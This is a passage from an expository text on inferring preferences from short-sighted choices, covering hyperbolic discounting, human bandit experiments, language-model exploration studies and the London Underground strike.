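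Even 0.2 may seem low, but many people who are still waiting at that point will never do the work. The second observer's prior contains 40 combinations of reward and discounting. Without noise, the person being observed would still be waiting with two days left in 16 of them. In four of those, she does the work in time. In five, the task was never worth doing, and in the other seven she keeps meaning to do it but finds the effort too great when the last day comes. The probability that she does the work in time is therefore one quarter, close to the textbook's figure, which also allows for noise.

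When she does the work after all, the optimal-agent observer changes his mind and infers that the reward is far greater than the cost and that she is extremely noisy, because only noise can explain why she passed up a good option so many times. The other observer also raises his estimate of the reward, but hardly changes his view of how noisy she is. If she had a similar task the following month, he would expect her to finish late again, while the optimal-agent observer would expect her to do it at some random time or not at all.

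Until the person does the work, the observer makes the opposite error from the one in the chocolate problem. The observer underestimates the utility of what she keeps putting off, and mistakes her delay for indifference.

Evans and colleagues describe a version in which the work never gets done. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, then puts it off for the remaining seven days. An optimal planner would either write the comments promptly or never promise them, because each day with the promise outstanding makes the planner slightly worse off. An observer who assumes optimal planning can therefore explain the broken promise only as noise. Both this observer and one who allows for discounting infer that the person places little value on helping the friend, but the second infers a somewhat higher value.

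### Doughnuts on the way to the vegetarian café

Hyperbolic discounting can also make people reverse their choices as a reward gets closer. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person with k = 1 takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because she values tomorrow's $110 at only $55. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, she values them at $3.23 and $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. Someone who discounted by the same factor for every day of delay would never switch, because the ratio between the values of the two options would stay the same.

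Her response depends on whether she expects to change her mind. A naive planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts the change. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who are looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the café is worth 10 and a doughnut 6 to both of them, and k = 1. The café is 14 steps away, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop after 11. At the start, Alice values the café at 10/15 = 0.67 and the doughnut at 6/12 = 0.5, so she sets off for the café. One step from the shop, she values the doughnut at 6/2 = 3 and the café, now four steps away, at 10/5 = 2. Alice, who is naive, goes in and has a doughnut.

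Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same, so she avoids the shop by taking a 16-step route to the café, which is still worth 10/17 = 0.59 to her. If that route were closed, she would head for the other doughnut shop, which is 10 steps from the start. She would expect to end up with a doughnut anyway, so she might as well have it sooner.

Alice's detour is informative because someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the closer shop. According to the researchers' model, either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner who prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop on her route.

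In a harder example, the same person chooses lunch three times, having doughnuts twice and once taking Beth's long way round to the café. An observer whose model leaves out time inconsistency concludes that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. If the model includes naive and sophisticated discounters, the observer assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, even though she went there only once. This probability is higher if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely.

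### What human judges inferred

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 subjects each saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had seen her go to the café twice before. They rated four explanations chosen from the most common ones in a pilot study. The explanations included a wish for variety and a liking for long walks. Subjects rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

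In the second experiment, the researchers removed the background information and let subjects write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They also closed a noodle shop on Beth's route. With less information, people mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Some wrote that Alice didn't know about the closer doughnut shop, or that she liked the farther one better. Others thought that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. For both routes, the three kinds of explanation that scored highest in the model also scored highest among the subjects.

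In the third experiment, which used the three lunches, 54 per cent of the 50 subjects judged that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but with 50 subjects that is about one standard error. The correct interval is about twice as wide and includes an even split, so the experiment does not show that most people would infer a preference for the café. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since a count would have favoured doughnuts two to one.

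These experiments compare the model with human intuition, and intuition could be wrong about Alice too. Evans and colleagues call for other standards by which to judge such algorithms. None of the experiments tests whether people can recognise a failure to explore, because nobody in the stories had to decide whether to try an unfamiliar restaurant for the sake of later lunches. The first two come closest to asking why someone acted as she did, but the judges in them were explaining temptation or ignorance of what was open. People who readily spot temptation might still conclude that a woman who eats green curry for a year simply loves it.

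### Planning to explore tomorrow

Hyperbolic discounting can also stop people from exploring. *Modeling Agents* leaves as an exercise what a hyperbolic discounter would do in the chocolate problem. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to the player, ten trials remain and k = 1. A full planner would try the unknown arm at once, since 10 is well below the threshold of 16.2.

If the hyperbolic player puts off trying the arm by one trial, she gives up an expected 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 today. But she also postpones an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7, the chocolate she would miss if the arm were empty, and from today's point of view the delay halves that loss. She saves 3.5 by giving up 3, so she plans to try the arm on the next trial. When that trial comes, she makes the same calculation. After several more postponements, too few trials remain to justify trying the arm, and she takes chocolate all ten times.

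An observer who assumes she plans optimally would conclude that chocolate is worth more than 16 to her. But if he asked about her plans, she would say on most of the early trials that she meant to try the other arm next. A player who plans only one trial ahead wouldn't intend to do that, and neither would someone who really loves chocolate.

### Patient people who cannot see far ahead

A person can also appear to discount the future when she does not. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider someone who cares about next year as much as about today but finds distant events harder to picture. When she imagines a future event, she gets a noisy impression of how good it will be. The noisier the impression, the more sensible it is for her to rely on what such events are usually like. Her best estimate is

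usual value + D(t) × (impression − usual value)

D(t) is 1 if she can picture the event perfectly and shrinks towards 0 as the noise grows. If the variance of the noise rises in proportion to the delay t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. Here k is the ratio of the noise variance added by each unit of delay to the variance among such events.

One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4, and swerving now would mean a loss of 2. Potholes usually cause a loss of about 1, and she can't see this one well from far away. With the noise Gabaix and Laibson assume, drivers in her position expect a loss of 1.3 on average, so they typically stay on course and hit it. An observer who knew how deep the pothole was might think she cared too little about the next few seconds.

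Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who studies such people and assumes they discount. Even if he knows everything else about their situation, he will estimate a discount function that matches D(t) exactly, although nobody in his data discounts. A diner who could barely picture next month's dinners might likewise undervalue a new dish without being impatient.

Poor foresight pulls estimates towards the usual value, whereas discounting pulls them towards zero. If dinners out are usually worth 1 and a particular one will be worth 0.5, a person with poor foresight will value it more the farther away it is, while a discounter will value it less.

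Commitment offers another test, though a weaker one. Someone with poor foresight has no reason to restrict her future choices, because she expects to see more clearly later. Beth does have a reason, so she walks two extra steps to avoid the doughnut shop. Alice would see no need, because she doesn't expect to be tempted. A person who refuses to bind herself could therefore be naive, like Alice, or merely unable to see ahead. Ericson and Laibson (2018) also stress in *Intertemporal Choice* that people can favour the present without wanting to commit themselves.

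Better evidence comes from studies that make the future easier to judge. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will seem more patient when they have experience of a task or time to think. They cite a study in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a task that resembled foraging. They also report that people who had an hour to think before dividing up some work chose more patiently. Their argument that intelligent people discount less because they forecast better is less convincing, since such people might just be more patient. The monkey result is harder to explain by differences in patience, because the same animals did both tasks.

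Even people who could look far ahead might choose not to because it takes too much effort. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder suggest that people neglect long-term consequences because each further step is harder to consider, and they use inverse reinforcement learning to measure that difficulty.

### Telling the planners apart

The deadline problem separates the three main kinds of short-sighted planner. A reward-myopic agent that looks one step ahead sees only the effort of the work and never does it. One that looks two or more steps ahead also sees the reward, and does the work on the first day if the reward outweighs the effort. An update-myopic agent also starts on the first day, because it counts all future rewards and has nothing to learn. Without noise, only the hyperbolic discounter leaves a worthwhile task until the last day.

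In Restaurant Search, the observer could tell the visitor that D is the good one. An update-myopic visitor will then walk there even if it is far beyond her bound. A reward-myopic visitor will not set out for D if it lies beyond her bound. Whether a hyperbolic discounter goes depends on the distance and on k.

| Planner | What it ignores or underweights | Typical behaviour | What distinguishes it |
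|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-myopic | All rewards and costs beyond the next C_g steps | Keeps taking chocolate; avoids work whose reward lies beyond its bound | Ignores a distant reward even when it knows exactly where it is |
| Update-myopic | Anything it would learn after the next C_m steps | Explores in simple bandits but settles for restaurant A | Goes to the distant restaurant once someone tells it which one is good |
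| Naive hyperbolic | Part of every delayed reward or cost, and its own future changes of mind | Puts off work and exploration; gives in to temptation on the way | Keeps making plans that it later abandons |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | Part of every delayed reward or cost | Takes a longer route to avoid temptation | Accepts a cost now to restrict its later choices |

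## Bandit experiments with people and with language models

In a laboratory bandit task, the experimenter sets the rewards for each arm, and all the arms give the same kind of reward, such as points or coins. A subject who keeps choosing one arm therefore can't be doing so because she prefers its kind of reward. She may expect less from the other arms, ignore the later trials, choose carelessly or tend to repeat her choices. Because the experimenter knows the rewards, he can test these explanations against each other and find out whether people who seem short-sighted really are.

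### Four arms and fifteen trials

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu (2013) analysed the choices of 451 people in an experiment at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games, each with four arms and 15 trials. Each pull either succeeded or failed, and an arm's chance of success stayed the same throughout a game. The screen showed every arm's successes and failures so far, so subjects had little to remember.

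Zhang and Yu compared several models of how people learn and choose. In some, the subject assumes each arm's chance of reward is fixed, and in others she thinks it may change from one trial to the next. She then either plans optimally or uses a simpler rule. Under the knowledge gradient policy, she takes all the remaining trials into account but assumes she will learn only from the next pull. Under ε-greedy, she chooses at random on a fixed share of trials and otherwise takes the arm that looks best. In another model, she calculates nothing and stays with an arm until it fails to give a reward. Zhang and Yu fitted each model to 19 of each person's games, tested it on the game they had left out, and repeated this 20 times.

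The knowledge gradient policy, combined with a suspicion of change, predicted the choices best. This is only weak evidence that subjects were update-myopic and planned just one step of learning. In simulated games, the knowledge gradient policy gave over 90 per cent probability to an optimal planner's choices, so the two are hard to tell apart in a task like this. Zhang and Yu also put the optimal planner at a disadvantage by giving it a rate of change they had estimated for the knowledge gradient policy, which saved computing time.

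Overall, subjects explored more than an optimal planner would. They often left an arm that had just given a reward, which the optimal planner almost never does. Early in a game, however, ε-greedy predicted their choices better than the knowledge gradient policy did, and later it predicted them worse. Zhang and Yu suggest that people may choose greedily at first because they discount future rewards.

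The subjects also seem to have been pessimistic. In the best-fitting model, they expected an untried arm to give a reward about 38 per cent of the time, although the experimenters had drawn the chances from a distribution that averaged 50 per cent. An observer who assumed that the subjects knew the true average might attribute their reluctance to try new arms to their planning, when it came from their low expectations.

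Every game had 15 trials, so the experiment can't show directly whether subjects took account of how many were left. They explored less as a game went on, but by then they also knew more about the arms.

### The same history with a different future

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, separated these two influences with a design called the Horizon Task. A subject plays many short games with two arms, whose payoffs vary around averages she doesn't know. For the first four trials of each game, she must pull the arm the experimenter indicates. She then gets either one free choice or six.

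In some games, the player sees one arm once and the other three times during the forced trials. In the rest, she sees each arm twice. The experimenter looks only at her first free choice, comparing games where it is her last choice with games where five more follow. Directed exploration is how much more often she picks the arm she has seen only once in the longer games. Random exploration is how much more often she picks the arm with the lower average in the longer games, when she has seen both arms equally often. Wilson and colleagues found that people do more of both kinds of exploration when they have more choices ahead of them.

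Comparing the first free choice in short and long games is the cleanest test of whether people look ahead. At that point the subject has the same information in both kinds of game, holds the same beliefs about the arms and puts the same value on a point, so any difference in her choice must be due to the choices that remain. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that the short games, which have only one free choice, also show how much she likes or dislikes uncertain options in themselves, and how variable her choices are when exploring has no use. Someone who just avoids unfamiliar arms will avoid them in both short and long games.

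The forced trials also help separate the effects of uncertainty and reward. *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* (Guo and Yu, 2021) explains that people pull the better arms more often when they choose freely. The arm they know least about is then usually also the one that has given the lowest rewards, and the experimenter can't tell whether they avoid it because of the uncertainty or the low rewards. The task is also quick. In the version that *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* describes, a participant plays 16 practice games and 128 test games in 30 to 45 minutes.

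A difference between short and long games shows that a subject looks beyond the current choice, but not how far. Suppose that an arm's payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, and that the subject starts with no idea of the averages. After the forced trials, the arm she has seen three times is ahead. With one free choice, she should take that arm however small its lead. With six, the knowledge gradient policy takes the less familiar arm unless the familiar one leads by more than about 3.9 points. For a reward-myopic player with a planning bound of 2, that threshold is only about 1.3 points. (Both thresholds are this reference's own calculations.) Both players would explore more in the longer game, and an experimenter could tell them apart only by the size of the change, which also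 depends on noise and prior beliefs. Adding games with two, three and four free choices would show where extra length stops increasing exploration.

The rise in random exploration matters to anyone who infers utilities with a softmax model. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, adding noise to one's choices can be a surprisingly effective way to explore, and people seem to add more noise when it is more useful. In a hypothetical example, a subject picks the arm with the higher average 80 per cent of the time when she has one choice to make and 70 per cent when she has six. An observer who holds α fixed would conclude that the difference between the arms matters 39 per cent less to her in the longer game, although a point is worth the same in both games.

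Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on different processes in the brain. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, researchers applied magnetic stimulation to an area at the front of the brain while people did the Horizon Task. They found that the area mattered only for directed exploration.

### Wrong beliefs and the habit of repeating

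When subjects explore less than an optimal planner would, the reason may be that their beliefs differ from those the experimenter assumed. Hudja and Woods (2025) write in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* that this is often hard to determine in earlier economic experiments. Horowitz (1973) didn't tell subjects how the experiment generated the arms. Anderson (2001) drew the payoffs of four arms from a different distribution than the one the instructions implied. Gans and colleagues (2007) inaccurately told subjects that every arm had paid in two out of three sample pulls. A subject who doubts such instructions may have good reason to avoid an arm that would be worth trying if they were accurate.

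Other designs make it harder to infer a short planning horizon from a greedy choice. Banks and colleagues (1997) studied a special case in which the optimal player is always myopic, so their greedy subjects may have planned perfectly. In some other experiments, including Meyer and Shi (1995), only one arm is unknown, as in the chocolate problem. The subject's task is then usually to decide when to stop trying that arm. She may also reject it because she dislikes unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), in which case she would reject it even on the last trial, when there is nothing left to plan for.

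In Hudja and Woods's experiment, each subject drew tickets from two or three boxes and was truthfully told that each box's chance of paying was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some had a fixed number of draws, while others played until the game ended at random. Hudja and Woods fitted 14 strategies from earlier research to each subject's choices. Most subjects either switched boxes with one probability after a success and another after a failure, or gradually came to favour the boxes that had paid more.

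Neither strategy fitted well enough. Subjects became less willing to switch as the game went on, even after the same result. They were also more likely to choose a box if they had chosen it last time, regardless of its past results. Hudja and Woods therefore added a bias towards the previous choice to two simple strategies, one of which considers only the expected payoff of the next draw. In every version of the game, one of the two biased strategies fitted an overwhelming majority of subjects best.

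An observer whose model omits this bias will mistake it for a preference. Suppose two boxes have identical records and the bias adds 2 to the scaled utility gap in a softmax model. The subject will then repeat her last choice 88 per cent of the time, and the observer will infer a scaled utility gap of 2 between boxes she values equally.

The good fit of the biased one-step strategy doesn't prove that people ignore the future. A subject who tends to repeat her choices explores less at any planning horizon, so either the bias or a short horizon can partly explain low exploration. An experimenter could separate the two by using forced trials and changing only their order. If the subject sees the same payoffs from each arm but has to pull a different arm last, a short-sighted planner without the bias will make the same next choice, while a subject with the bias will be more likely to choose the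 arm she has just pulled.

### Expecting the arms to change

A person who plans far ahead may still see little point in exploring if she thinks what she learns will soon be out of date. In the chocolate problem, this belief can have exactly the same effect as a short horizon.

Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and the player values all future trials equally. She believes that, between one trial and the next, the contents of the second arm stay the same with probability γ. Otherwise the experimenter draws them again, with the same 30 per cent chance of champagne. If she finds champagne, she keeps pulling the arm until it comes up empty. She should try the arm if

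c < pV / (p + (1 − p)(1 − γ)) = 6 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − γ))

This is the same as the earlier threshold for a player who counts h trials and thinks the arm never changes, with h equal to 1/(1 − γ). The two match because each set of contents lasts 1/(1 − γ) trials on average. After a new draw, the player faces the same gamble as at the start, which is worth nothing to someone exactly at the threshold.

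Zhang and Yu's best-fitting model has a γ of 0.81, as though subjects expected an arm to change about once every five trials. In the endless chocolate game, a player with that belief would not try the second arm if chocolate were worth more than 13.9 to her. Neither would a player who thought the arm never changed but planned only 5.3 trials ahead. An observer who assumed full planning and a fixed prize would conclude that both players valued chocolate at 20 or more. He could correct his estimate by assuming either that they plan less far ahead or that they expect the arm to change, and their refusal to explore would fit either assumption.

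Telling people that the arms are stable may not rule out the explanation that they expect change. Zhang and Yu's subjects knew that the experimenters had made only one draw to set each arm's chance of paying, yet a model in which people expect change still described their choices better than one in which they don't. A fuller record of choices is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. Someone who expects change gives extra weight to recent results, so a few failures can drive her away from an arm with a good record. She also has a reason to go back and check an arm that she gave up on long ago. A short-sighted player who thinks the arms are stable has no reason to favor recent results or to recheck old arms.

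The belief can therefore make people explore more as well as less. In Zhang and Yu's data, it helps explain why subjects switched away from arms that had just given a reward. Guo and Yu found a similar effect when they reanalysed an experiment in which 21 participants each played 128 games with three arms. After six forced choices, participants had between one and six free choices, but didn't know how many they would get.

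Guo and Yu compared three models of learning. In each, a participant could add a bonus to an arm's estimated payoff in proportion to her uncertainty about it. In the best model, estimates drifted between trials, although participants had been told that the arms would not change during a game. This model attributed more than half of the first free choices to the bonus, while a model with fixed payoffs attributed more of the choices to noise. Estimates of how much people explore on purpose therefore depend on what the observer assumes about their learning.

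The estimated size of the bonus may not be reliable, however. In the fitted model, estimates drift towards an average of about −82 points, although real payoffs ranged from 1 to 100. With the average parameters, the estimate for an arm the participant has never seen falls from 40 points to about 2 during the six forced trials. Only a large bonus can then explain why most participants chose that arm more often than not. Guo and Yu recovered the parameters from simulated data, but that only shows that the method works if people learn the way the model assumes. Participants also didn't know how many free choices they had, so a liking for novelty could explain the bonus just as well as planning could.

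### Language models that give up on the best arm

Experimenters can give the same games to language models. In a prompt, they describe the game, set the goal of earning as much as possible, list the results so far and ask for the next choice.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all of which newer models have since surpassed. In the main game, one of five arms gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The prompt included the number of rounds, usually 100. The researchers tried 32 prompt designs, varying the wording, the presentation of past results and whether they asked the model to reason in writing.

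They counted the runs in which a model never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. The table gives this count for three ways of prompting GPT-4, with ten runs each, and shows how often each player chose the arm with the best average so far. The greedy algorithm, included for comparison, tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the best average. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often.

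| Player | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Rounds spent on the arm with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt, full list of results | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, summary of results | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint to explore, written reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| UCB algorithm | 2% | 76% |

With the plain prompt and the full list, GPT-4 gave up on the best arm about as often as the greedy algorithm. But it chose the arm with the best average in only about half of the rounds, less often than UCB. A one-step planner that kept track of the results would have chosen it more often. When the researchers replaced the list with each arm's average and number of pulls, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a one-step planner. Fitting a planning horizon to its choices could therefore give different estimates depending on how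 the prompt presented the same kind of information.

Running the game for longer didn't help. Over 500 rounds with the plain prompt and the full list, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs. The only successful design combined the summary with a hint to explore and repeated reminders to reason in writing. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds with this design, GPT-4 went the whole second half without choosing the best arm only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the researchers replaced the summary with the full list.

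Two other designs asked GPT-4 for probabilities instead of a single choice. It never abandoned the best arm, but it spread its choices almost evenly and didn't settle on the better arms. An observer might think it was indifferent between the arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues examined individual GPT-3.5 decisions to find the cause of the failures, but found it hard to distinguish the model from standard algorithms and left the question open.

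### Copying, and failing to act on a correct calculation

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. They used bandits with 5, 10 or 20 arms and 50 steps each. When the models wrote out their reasoning on ten-armed bandits, the smallest tried an average of four arms and the two larger ones tried six and a half. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. The models rarely tried a new arm after the first ten steps.

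A model may also repeat an arm because the prompt mentions it often, which looks like short-sightedness. To test this, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent arm in 96 per cent of cases, even when that arm gave poor rewards. The largest did so in 14 per cent of cases and tended instead to choose the arm that had given the best rewards.

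The smallest model, then, may choose an arm that doesn't even look best for the next step, which a planning horizon of one can't explain. Schmied and colleagues suspect the copying comes from training on text, where predicting what comes next often rewards repetition. An observer who read the repeated choices as a preference would be measuring something the experimenters had put into the prompt.

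The largest model's greediness has a different explanation. The researchers asked it to work out the UCB scores for each arm and then act on them. It identified the arm with the highest score 87 per cent of the time. Among those correct calculations, however, it followed the score in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (The introduction to the paper gives this last figure as 64 per cent.)

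A UCB score includes a bonus for trying less familiar arms, so the model chose greedily because it failed to act on its calculation, not because it left out the value of exploring. This shows that a model can choose greedily even when its calculation favours exploration, but not that it would have valued information without help, since the researchers had told it which algorithm to use.

Schmied and colleagues then tried to get the models to explore more. Requiring them to try every arm once at the start helped most, and brought the largest model close to UCB. The researchers also trained the smaller models on the rewards from their own games. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 12 percentage points more of the arms. It also copied less. When an arm had appeared up to ten extra times, the model chose the most frequent arm 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per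 cent before training.

Adding a 1-point bonus during training for each new arm tried raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Because the bonus rewards exploration immediately, even a one-step planner would learn to try new arms. The trained model's exploration is therefore not evidence of a longer planning horizon.

Gemma 2 is small by current standards. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but called for tests on those models. They also warned that 50 steps were too few for games with 20 arms.

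*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) meets the same difficulty in interpreting choices. It fits a softmax model to language models' choices between two arms, and the estimated consistency reaches a ceiling. The language models may really choose too rigidly, or the softmax model may leave out something, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. The paper proposes adding that tendency to the softmax model, along with occasional lapses and badly formatted answers, to test which explanation is right.

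*DORA Explorer* (2026) describes a way to make language models explore without further training. In bandits, a weight on a preset schedule shifts the agent from exploration early in the game to exploitation later. An observer might wrongly attribute this shift to the agent counting the remaining trials. According to the paper, some of a language model's apparent errors are invalid answers or accidents in converting text into an action, because the model has to give its choice in words.

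### Greedy steps when there is nothing to learn

A planner can also be short-sighted when it already knows its surroundings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They had language models answer questions by following links from one fact to the next in a network. They gave the models a part of the network that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so the models didn't need to explore to learn how the network worked.

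The researchers kept the language model the same and changed only the rule for choosing links. The single-step rule takes the link that scores best immediately. Beam search keeps several paths open but still ranks them by the scores of the steps taken so far. The lookahead rule simulates a few steps before it chooses. Their own method, FLARE, simulates more paths, uses the outcomes to revise its estimate of the first step, and plans again after every move.

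Some links were traps that scored well at first but led away from the answer. The table gives averages across the researchers' datasets.

| Rule | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Accuracy fell as questions required more steps, and it fell faster without lookahead. The rules performed equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first link, and all of them failed when it was forced into a trap, so most of the damage came from the first choice. Unlike a bandit player, who can return to a neglected arm on any trial, an agent that stays on a bad path may have no easy way back, even if it has no tendency to repeat itself.

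The results show clearly what a short horizon does, because the researchers built one into the single-step rule. They are weaker evidence of how far a language model looks ahead when nobody imposes a rule. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to the single-step rule, but they assume this in their formal analysis. They also prove that the loss from choosing greedily can be arbitrarily large, much as the observer's error in the chocolate problem grew without limit as the prize became rarer and larger.

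The experiment could test observers, because the agent's goal and planning rule are both known. An observer who assumed optimal planning would have to conclude that a single-step agent often preferred the trap to the answer, or that its choices were extremely noisy. If they allowed for a horizon of one, they could recover the true goal from the same path.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, report that agents committed early in a setting where they did have to learn. Five language models investigated artificial worlds with hidden rules, for example by crossing imaginary organisms to work out how they inherit traits. The models often stuck to the first pattern they found, and some stopped investigating early.

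A model that stops early may look short-sighted, as if it undervalued information, when it loses little by stopping because it can't make good use of a long record. Results from the genetics task suggest this possibility. When the researchers let DeepSeek-V3 decide when to finish, it made about 12 tool calls instead of 71 and scored slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points when given the same choice.

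### Which experiments changed the horizon

The word "horizon" refers to several different things in this research, and only some of the experiments varied the number of choices left.

| Study | Subjects | Length of the task | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | People | One or six free choices | The number of choices left, after comparable forced trials |
| Zhang and Yu | People | 15 trials | Nothing; all games had the same length |
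| Guo and Yu | People | One to six free choices | The number of choices, but participants didn't know it |
| Hudja and Woods | People | A fixed number of draws or a random ending | How the game ended |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Language models | Usually 100 rounds | A few longer runs, as a check on the main results |
| Schmied and colleagues | Language models | 50 steps | Nothing; all games had the same length |
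| Wang and colleagues | Language models with imposed planning rules | Depends on the question | The number of steps needed to reach the answer |
| Luo and colleagues | Language models | Up to 50 steps, or as many as the model chose | The number of hidden rules, and whether the model could decide when to stop |

Only the Horizon Task compares first choices that differ only in how many more choices will follow. This comparison would be easier to make with a language model than with a person. An experimenter could give the model exactly the same list of results in two separate sessions and change only the number of remaining rounds stated in the prompt. A model without access to the first session would not remember it, as a person might.

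If the model chose the less familiar arm more often when it had more rounds left, its choices would depend on the task's horizon. If its choices stayed the same, it might be planning only one step ahead, or it might be ignoring the number of rounds left. The experimenter could rearrange the list of past pulls so that a different arm came last, while keeping each arm's number of pulls and total payoff the same. A one-step planner that treated the arms as stable would choose as before. A model that changed its choice would be responding to the order of the list, so its earlier repetition would be weak evidence about either its horizon or its preferences.

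## What happens when people are made to try something else

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change how many choices a subject has left. Outside it, an accident sometimes takes away people's usual choice for a few days, and an observer can see whether they return to it. If the woman orders green curry because she likes it better than the duck, she should go back to it after a week when the kitchen had none, but if she had just never tried the duck, she might not.

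### The London Underground strike

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike by London Underground workers closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the strike to find out whether commuters had been taking their best routes.

Transport for London provided four weeks of travel-card records, which show where and when each card entered and left the network. The sample included 18,113 people who took the Underground in the morning rush hour on every working day outside the strike and on at least one strike day. A person's usual journey was the pair of stations she used most often before the strike.

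Larcom and colleagues then compared how much affected and unaffected commuters changed their behaviour after the strike. The records don't show where people changed trains, so nobody can tell exactly whose journey the strike blocked, and the researchers tried several definitions of an affected commuter. They also counted how many of 6,946 regulars, who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, made a different one on the last working day in the data.

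| Who counts as affected | Extra fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share of regulars who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who left her usual journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Anyone whose usual first or last station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Anyone whose journey took at least 20% more or less time | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the top row because its unaffected commuters hardly changed their behaviour after the strike. In the other rows, the supposedly unaffected commuters also moved away from their usual journeys, probably because many had to change trains somewhere else. But the top row has a weakness too, because someone who started a new job that week would count as affected and would keep her new route for reasons unrelated to the strike. Commuters don't choose which stations close, so the 2.6 points in the middle row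 are a safer minimum. London Centric, reporting on a later strike, gives Larcom's finding as around 5 per cent. The published study used a larger sample, of nearly 100,000 commuters according to *Mind the gap*, a 2017 newspaper column.

The average saving was small, at about 20 seconds each way, or 1 per cent of a 32-minute journey, relative to unaffected commuters. With the preferred definition, more than half of that difference came from unaffected commuters' journeys getting slower. The average also includes people who went back to their old routes, and it leaves out benefits that a travel card can't record, such as a quieter train. Larcom and colleagues calculate that if the people who switched kept their new routes for four years, their gains would outweigh the delays that all affected commuters suffered during the strike.

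### Why they had not looked sooner

The commuters who stayed with a new route evidently had not preferred their old one. Those who went back may have had the best route all along, but their return is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because most had tried only one or two alternatives, on two days when the trains were crowded and infrequent.

A lasting switch also doesn't show that someone had been short-sighted. The pessimist in the chocolate problem gives the second arm a 5 per cent chance of champagne and is right not to try it. If her estimate is accurate and a strike forces twenty such players to pull that arm, on average one of them will find champagne and never go back to chocolate, even though all twenty had planned perfectly. To show that commuters searched too little, one has to compare what they could expect to gain from a trial with what they would have given up to make it.

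Larcom and colleagues estimated how much a commuter could expect to gain by trying a new route. They took an earlier estimate that cutting 44 minutes from a day's commuting is worth about 35 per cent of monthly income, and scaled it down to 40 seconds a day. Over four years, discounted at 4 per cent a year, that saving is worth about £380. A commuter who planned optimally and expected this gain would refuse to try the most promising new route for one day only if the trial cost her more than £380. The researchers consider so high a cost implausible. The threshold is still about £100 at a discount rate of 80 per cent a year, and £270 in a standard model of people who give extra weight to the present.

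Ordinary impatience is therefore a poor explanation, but Larcom and colleagues did not test a planning horizon of a few days. Spread over four years of working days, £380 is less than 40 pence a day. A commuter who considered only the coming week would see a gain of under £2, which the risk of arriving late once could easily outweigh. The difference between a low discount factor and a short horizon matters much more here than it may seem to in the curry example.

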